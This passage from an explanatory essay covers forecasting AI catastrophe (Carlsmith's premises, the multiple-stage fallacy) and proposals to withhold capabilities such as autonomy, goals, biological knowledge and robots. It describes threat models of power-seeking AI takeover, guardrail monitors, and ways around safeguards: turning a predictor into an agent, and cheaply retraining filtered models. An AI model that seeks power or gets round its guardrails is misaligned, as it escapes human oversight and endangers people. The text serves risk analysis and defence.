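| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
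| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the first of Carlsmith's premises is about when capabilities arrive. He calls his probabilities unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, he got overall estimates from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his own overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

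He also treats the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this whole way of estimating. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, which implies about 2 per cent overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, identifies three mistakes that people make when they multiply stages:

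- They don't update enough on the earlier stages. A candidate who has won four contests is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so more likely to win the fifth.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it.
- They avoid probabilities near 100 per cent, so every extra stage lowers the total.

The reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable. His more likely error was thinking that if Trump passed four stages, he would still have only an even chance at each of the others.

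Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. People who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step about 50 per cent, so the combined probability of n steps is about 1 in 2ⁿ. This is 12.5 per cent for three steps and about 1.5 per cent for six, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent is between the two. Soares's own estimate also fell, from 77 per cent with three steps to 69 per cent with six.

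Soares recommends breaking down survival in the same way, as in his essay on AGI ruin. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (a 50 per cent chance), a fairly easy technical problem (75 per cent), and researchers who are competent and careful about safety (60 per cent). Multiplying these illustrative figures gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival and a 77.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith replies that the result depends mostly on whether survival needs all three, which is far from certain.

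### Conditional probabilities

The reply to Yudkowsky is that multiplication gives the right answer if each probability properly takes account of the earlier steps. The rule for three events is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Hacking has a 93 per cent chance of having arrived by 2030. If route A's dates move together, persuasion's chance rises from 69 to 74 per cent when hacking has arrived, and planning's rises from 31 to 45 per cent when both have. The chance that all three have arrived by 2030 is therefore 0.93 × 0.74 × 0.45 = 0.31. Using the original 69 and 31 per cent would wrongly give 0.20.

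One of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, but Kaufman had made each probability depend on the earlier steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman points out that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, and get better results than by guessing the total. He accepts that it is hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen. In the first version of his estimate, the many entries for "other" problems also gave a combined 75 per cent chance of failure.

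A forecaster can make each probability conditional on the earlier steps and still estimate it badly. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog explicitly conditioned each of five stages on the earlier ones and put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the blogger still relied on general uncertainty about each step. Harms thinks that someone who has assumed four specific things went wrong should instead ask what the world would then be like.

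Forecasts made in 2023 give some evidence of how much the method matters. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, estimated the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. According to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, multiplying the group's median for each premise gives about 0.2 per cent, but the group's median for the whole scenario was 1 per cent. The fallacy may not explain all of this fivefold gap, because the medians can come from different people, so their product needn't match any one person's view.

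Carlsmith argues that some claims really do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He recommends finding whatever links the steps and making it a premise of its own. An assessor can do the same with capability dates. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a much better training method appears before 2030, and that the skills' dates are otherwise independent:

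| Chance of having arrived by 2030 | Hacking | Persuasion | Planning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the new method | 99% | 90% | 60% | 53% |
| Without it | 87% | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| Average | 93% | 69% | 31% | 27% |

The averages for the separate skills match the original forecasts, but the chance of having all three is 27 per cent instead of 20. Most people will find it easier to estimate the two cases separately than to choose a correlation.

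### Piling up routes

The opposite mistake makes a catastrophe look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes greatly overestimates the total. If ten independent routes each have a 2 per cent chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 18 per cent. Putting each at 5 per cent would give 40 per cent. People seldom do this sum explicitly, and may just say that there are many routes to disaster, leaving the listener to overestimate the total.

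Routes can also overlap. If ten routes each have a 10 per cent chance and are independent, their combined chance is about 65 per cent. If all ten depend only on the same capability, the combined chance is 10 per cent. An assessor should therefore group routes that share a gating capability before combining them.

Dividing time into many periods has a similar effect. Harms gives the example of someone who finds a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligent AI reasonable for any single year. Over a century, that implies a 63 per cent chance that the AI kills everyone. But a world that had lived safely with such AI for 60 years would probably have learned how to control it, so its chance of surviving the next year should be higher than it was in the first.

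An assessor can check for both mistakes by estimating the total probability directly, then with a few broad steps, then with many narrow ones. If the answers differ widely, at least one set of probabilities is wrong. The direct estimate isn't necessarily the best, because an assessor who doesn't list the steps can miss a requirement.

### What to monitor

An assessor should watch the gating capability on the route most likely to open first. In the example with independent dates and no planning software, route B opens first in about 71 per cent of cases, so its gating capability, AI research, deserves the most attention. Planning is the slowest capability on the list, but it gates the route that will probably open second.

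With the planning software, Route A opens first in about 54 per cent of cases, and persuasion becomes the skill most likely to complete it. An assessor still waiting for progress in planning would be watching the wrong skill, so the software should have been on the watch list from the start.

Other events can also change which capability is the gating one:

| Event | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
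| A skill arrives earlier or later than expected | Move the dates of skills that depend on the same causes |
| A tool, service or group of people can do a missing skill's work | Add it as an alternative to that skill |
| People give AI systems new access, such as control of weapons | Remove any skill that this access makes unnecessary |
| Defences improve or get worse | Change the level that a skill has to reach |
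| Someone identifies another route | Add the route and its dates |

Even a skill that is unlikely to come last can change the forecast for the others. If hacking arrived in 2026, a year early, and its date had a correlation of 0.5 with planning's, planning's median would move half a year earlier, from 2031 to mid-2030. If the two dates were independent, the median would not change. The assessor should choose the correlation beforehand, because afterwards they may be tempted to dismiss an early arrival as a special case.

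Tests of AI models can reveal only some of these events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats a model's capabilities as the start of a path to harm and maps the later steps so that people can find measures for each. Someone also has to track what people connect AI systems to, which services those systems can buy and how well defenders are doing. A company that tests its own models may have little of this information, so it would need regular reports from the customers, suppliers and government agencies that have it.

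## Remove one necessary capability

If a route to catastrophe needs several capabilities, developers can close it by leaving out just one. They wouldn't have to wait and see which capability arrives last, because they could choose one and withhold it. Four questions test any proposal of this kind:

1. Does every route that matters need the capability?
2. Can someone restore it?
3. What useful work would people lose without it?
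4. Will other developers withhold it too?

Once a developer withholds a capability, the danger date becomes the earliest of:

- the date when a route that doesn't need the capability opens
- the date when someone restores the capability and completes the original route
- the date when another developer's system completes the original route

Suppose, with invented dates, that a route to catastrophe would open in 2028 unless a developer withheld one capability. If the developer withholds it, a rival will still have a complete system in 2029, users could restore the capability in 2030, and another route opens in 2035. Withholding the capability therefore delays the earliest possible catastrophe by one year. The delay would be two years if every developer withheld it, and seven if, in addition, nobody could restore it. The formula doesn't include the work lost by going without the capability,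 but that loss affects how willing developers are to withhold it and how hard users try to restore it.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is the range of tasks a system can do and adapt to, and intelligence is how well it does them. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. The program AlphaGo was superhuman, but only at Go. A model that only answers questions, on any subject, can be general and intelligent without being autonomous.

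Aguirre would let developers build all of these, with more care where a system has two of the properties. He would bar them from building systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts, unless someone can show that such systems are controllable. He thinks the combination is what makes people so effective, and that a system lacking any one of the three would remain a tool and could not replace people entirely.

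His main means of enforcement is liability. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. As a backstop, governments would cap training computation at 10²⁷ operations per model, more than any model had used when Aguirre wrote, and the computation used to run a model at 10²⁰ operations per second.

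An autonomous takeover probably needs all three properties, but misuse doesn't, because the person supplies the autonomy. Aguirre therefore suggests stricter regulation for an AI that is expert in virology, even if it is narrow and passive.

Autonomy also looks easy to restore. Aguirre concedes that progress on one property tends to bring progress on the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that isn't easy to make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. He also proposes combining limited tools into larger systems that are general and highly capable but stay under strict human control. The safety of such a system would depend on people keeping that control, because the combined tools would have most of the capabilities a takeover needs.

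Aguirre expects people to lose little. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer to find, and calls this a real loss. But he argues that waiting keeps most of the benefits available for later, while a disaster could end them.

He doesn't expect developers to hold back on their own. At a minimum, the United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence, then agree on ways to check each other. Checking is feasible because very few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, and the chips could be designed to stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed.

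The caps would weaken over time, however. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the leading models, then after three years a developer that stayed under the cap could train a system that would once have needed about 16 times as much computation. After five years, the factor would be nearly 100. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or find another way to limit what models can do.

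### An AI without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose removing an AI's goals. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A person who is completely paralysed may be very intelligent but cannot act, and so has no affordances. They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

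The proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals and very few ways to act on the world. The design restricts both because agency comes in degrees and either restriction might fail on its own.

The system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain what people have observed and estimates how likely each is. The other takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. For example, it might estimate a 70 per cent probability that a new drug will lower blood pressure.

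The safety argument depends on how the system learns. Its training has a single best solution, the correct probability given the theories and the data, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer for its effect on the world. A prediction can still change what happens, as when a forecast influences an election. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen in a world where the AI didn't exist or had no influence.

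A team led by Bengio has since developed a more formal argument for this work. LawZero announced it as a mathematical safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues that an AI can predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself, and that the constraints that make it accurate also penalize coordinated deception. But real training only approximates the best solution, so a working system could fall short of the ideal one.

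A user could also write a short program that turns the predictor into an agent. The program queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. The user supplies the goal, the program supplies the affordances, and the reports give the predictor information about its situation. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent it.

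Bengio and colleagues reply that the same kind of AI can serve as a guardrail. Before the system gives an answer or an agent acts, a separate copy estimates the probability of harm and blocks anything above a set threshold. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, the guardrail forecasts the consequences, and independent checks and operational controls provide further protection. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and they say society will also need laws and treaties.

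The guardrail is a good answer when a company runs the whole system on its own computers, but anyone else who has a copy of the predictor can run the program without the guardrail. An agent with a guardrail also has intelligence, affordances and a goal again, so its safety comes from the guardrail and no longer from lacking one of the three.

Removing an AI's goals therefore helps most against a takeover that no person directs, and much less against misuse. People would mostly give up AI work that requires acting without supervision, since a Scientist AI could still suggest hypotheses and help design experiments.

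### Keeping knowledge out of a language model

Developers can also keep knowledge from a model by removing documents from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter language models, training some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats.

The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used the same filter in that stage, but in a shorter final stage a second AI model reviewed the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. This review took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

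The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with questions related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. When the filtered models judged each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options, possibly because the wording contained clues. The researchers saw no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

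The knowledge was also hard to put back by retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after training, such as "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget something, usually fail within a few hundred steps. They often suppress the knowledge but leave most of it in the model, so a little more training brings it back. One such safeguard quickly stopped working after the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

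Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models then answered well. An AI that can search the internet may therefore make up for a gap in its training.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who could find the information with a search tool might not need the AI. This is convincing when the answer is in one short passage, but less so when someone has to find and combine information from dozens of papers, which a model may do much better than a beginner.

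They also tested circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes hazardous text. It stopped models from using the abstracts and worked well alongside filtering. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Filtering training data may work only for some kinds of capability. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be toxic or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, developers can't filter out deception or the pursuit of power, because too much ordinary writing describes people who lie, bargain and compete.

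### Biological models trained without viral data

Specialised biological models learn from protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers often publish them for anyone to download, so a safeguard has to keep working whatever changes users make to the model. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) used Evo 2 to set up tests of how far retraining can undo such a filter.

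Evo 2 had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so nobody could tell from Evo 2 alone what the filter had achieved. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with and without data on viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. The researchers scored each model by how closely its rankings correlated with laboratory results. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

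| Proteins | Improvement without filtering | Improvement with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Increasing model size improved the filtered models almost as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only about a third as much on viral proteins, so filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that found the same trend in language models, one with up to 1.8 billion parameters and one with up to 5 billion. This is encouraging because larger models could have been better at working out the missing material from everything else they had learned.

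However, retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the retraining runs in O'Brien and colleagues' study would cost about $50.

Between the two largest protein models, the cost of restoring a model rose roughly in proportion to its size. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times bigger would cost several thousand dollars, which a small group could still afford. Computing time may not be the main expense, though. O'Brien and colleagues note that the hazardous-knowledge tests they used and the accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create. Someone trying to restore truly dangerous knowledge would need suitable data and the expertise to recognise it.

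For protein models, most of the relevant data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They found that models needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on it and learned little about it from other families, which is one reason to think that data controls could help.

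All these tests measure knowledge or prediction, and none shows how much harder filtering would make it to cause a disease outbreak. Filtering can hinder people who rely on the model for knowledge, but it does little to stop an expert who already has that knowledge. It also hampers legitimate researchers, because a model that handles viral proteins badly is less useful for vaccine work.

A method from one of the 2026 language-model studies could reduce that drawback. Developers train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in one part, then remove that part before general release. They can keep the complete version for trusted users, but someone might steal it.

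Many developers already filter their data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the companies that mentioned filtering for harmful content did not say precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. So an outsider can't tell whether these companies all withhold the same knowledge. If one comparable model is unfiltered and freely available, an attacker can use that one.

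### Withholding robots and laboratories

The missing capability can be hardware as well as a skill. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if an attacker, or an AI acting on its own, took over large numbers of robots. In their worst case, the robots can move around easily, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence. They suggest keeping robots with all three features out of some places and banning armed versions from all civilian use.

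They also suggest giving each robot only the features its job requires. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less damage than a hijacked humanoid. Other options include using narrow AI to control robots, blocking unauthorised wireless signals and allowing software updates only through a cable at an approved charging station.

Limits on hardware should last longer than limits on software. An attacker who gets past the security of a robot with arms, legs and a powerful computer can give it new instructions, but can't use software to add arms to a robot built without them. Restrictions would therefore achieve most if imposed before millions of general-purpose robots are in use, and Vermeer and colleagues urge governments to start now, while designs are still cheap to change.

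A shortage of robots would hold back extinction by direct attack and a coup that relied on robot soldiers, but not takeovers that need little physical work. Vermeer and colleagues would also let governments allow armed military robots, so a civilian ban might not prevent even the coup.

Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, ways to restrict robots without harming the economy, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They also expect enforcement problems. Criminals could build forbidden robots, companies could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors might have too many machines to check. Many leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese, so the United States could control which robots they sell in the country but not which ones they build.

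Nobody can download laboratory equipment or materials either, so suppliers that refuse to serve unknown customers could stop a novice, though not a scientist who already has a laboratory.

### What the market rewards

Developers have strong commercial reasons to build the systems that Aguirre and Bengio want them to avoid. Aguirre argues that AI companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human workers. A system that waits for instructions, or does only one job, can replace far fewer workers. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around $10 quadrillion, and warn that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems.

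In 2025, companies were promoting the "year of the agent", and by the time of the Hugging Face intrusion in 2026, models could act with little human direction. Developers would now have to take autonomy away from customers who already use it, which is harder than never offering it.

Developers can withhold knowledge of biological threats from a model without giving up much income. Few customers would pay for that knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues removed much of it with no measured loss in the model's other abilities. Hacking skills are harder to withhold, because they are close to the skills that programmers and security teams pay for.

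Both proposals include ways to change these incentives. Aguirre's liability rules would make autonomy expensive for the company that sells it. Bengio and colleagues hope that if people can get many of AI's benefits from a safer system, governments will agree more easily to limit other systems. Both ideas are reasonable, but they depend on governments acting together, and a country that expects its rivals to break an agreement has a reason to break it first.

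### How long each restriction could last

Specialist knowledge and physical access seem easiest to withhold. Autonomy and goals matter more for a takeover but are much harder to keep out of general-purpose AI. The time estimates below are judgements.

| What is missing | Route it could close | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge, in a model that only its developer can modify | Misuse by a novice who relies on what the model knows | Months to years, until the novice finds the information elsewhere or a similar unfiltered model appears |
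| Biological knowledge, in a model anyone can download | The same | Possibly only days, once someone has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model |
| Goals | A takeover that no person directs | Until someone puts the model inside a program that acts |
| Autonomy, in highly capable general models | Autonomous takeover | Already failing; perhaps several years under an enforced international agreement |
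| Capable general-purpose robots | Extinction by direct attack; a coup that needs robot soldiers | Years while such robots are rare; much less once they are common and only software restricts them |

Restrictions can last longer when combined. Filtering works better if attackers also have trouble getting the data to reverse it, and limits on robots work better if suppliers control who can buy the parts. An assessor who relies on a capability staying missing should therefore name the events that would end the protection, such as the theft of a model or the release of a rival model trained on unfiltered data, and re-estimate when a catastrophe could happen if one occurs.
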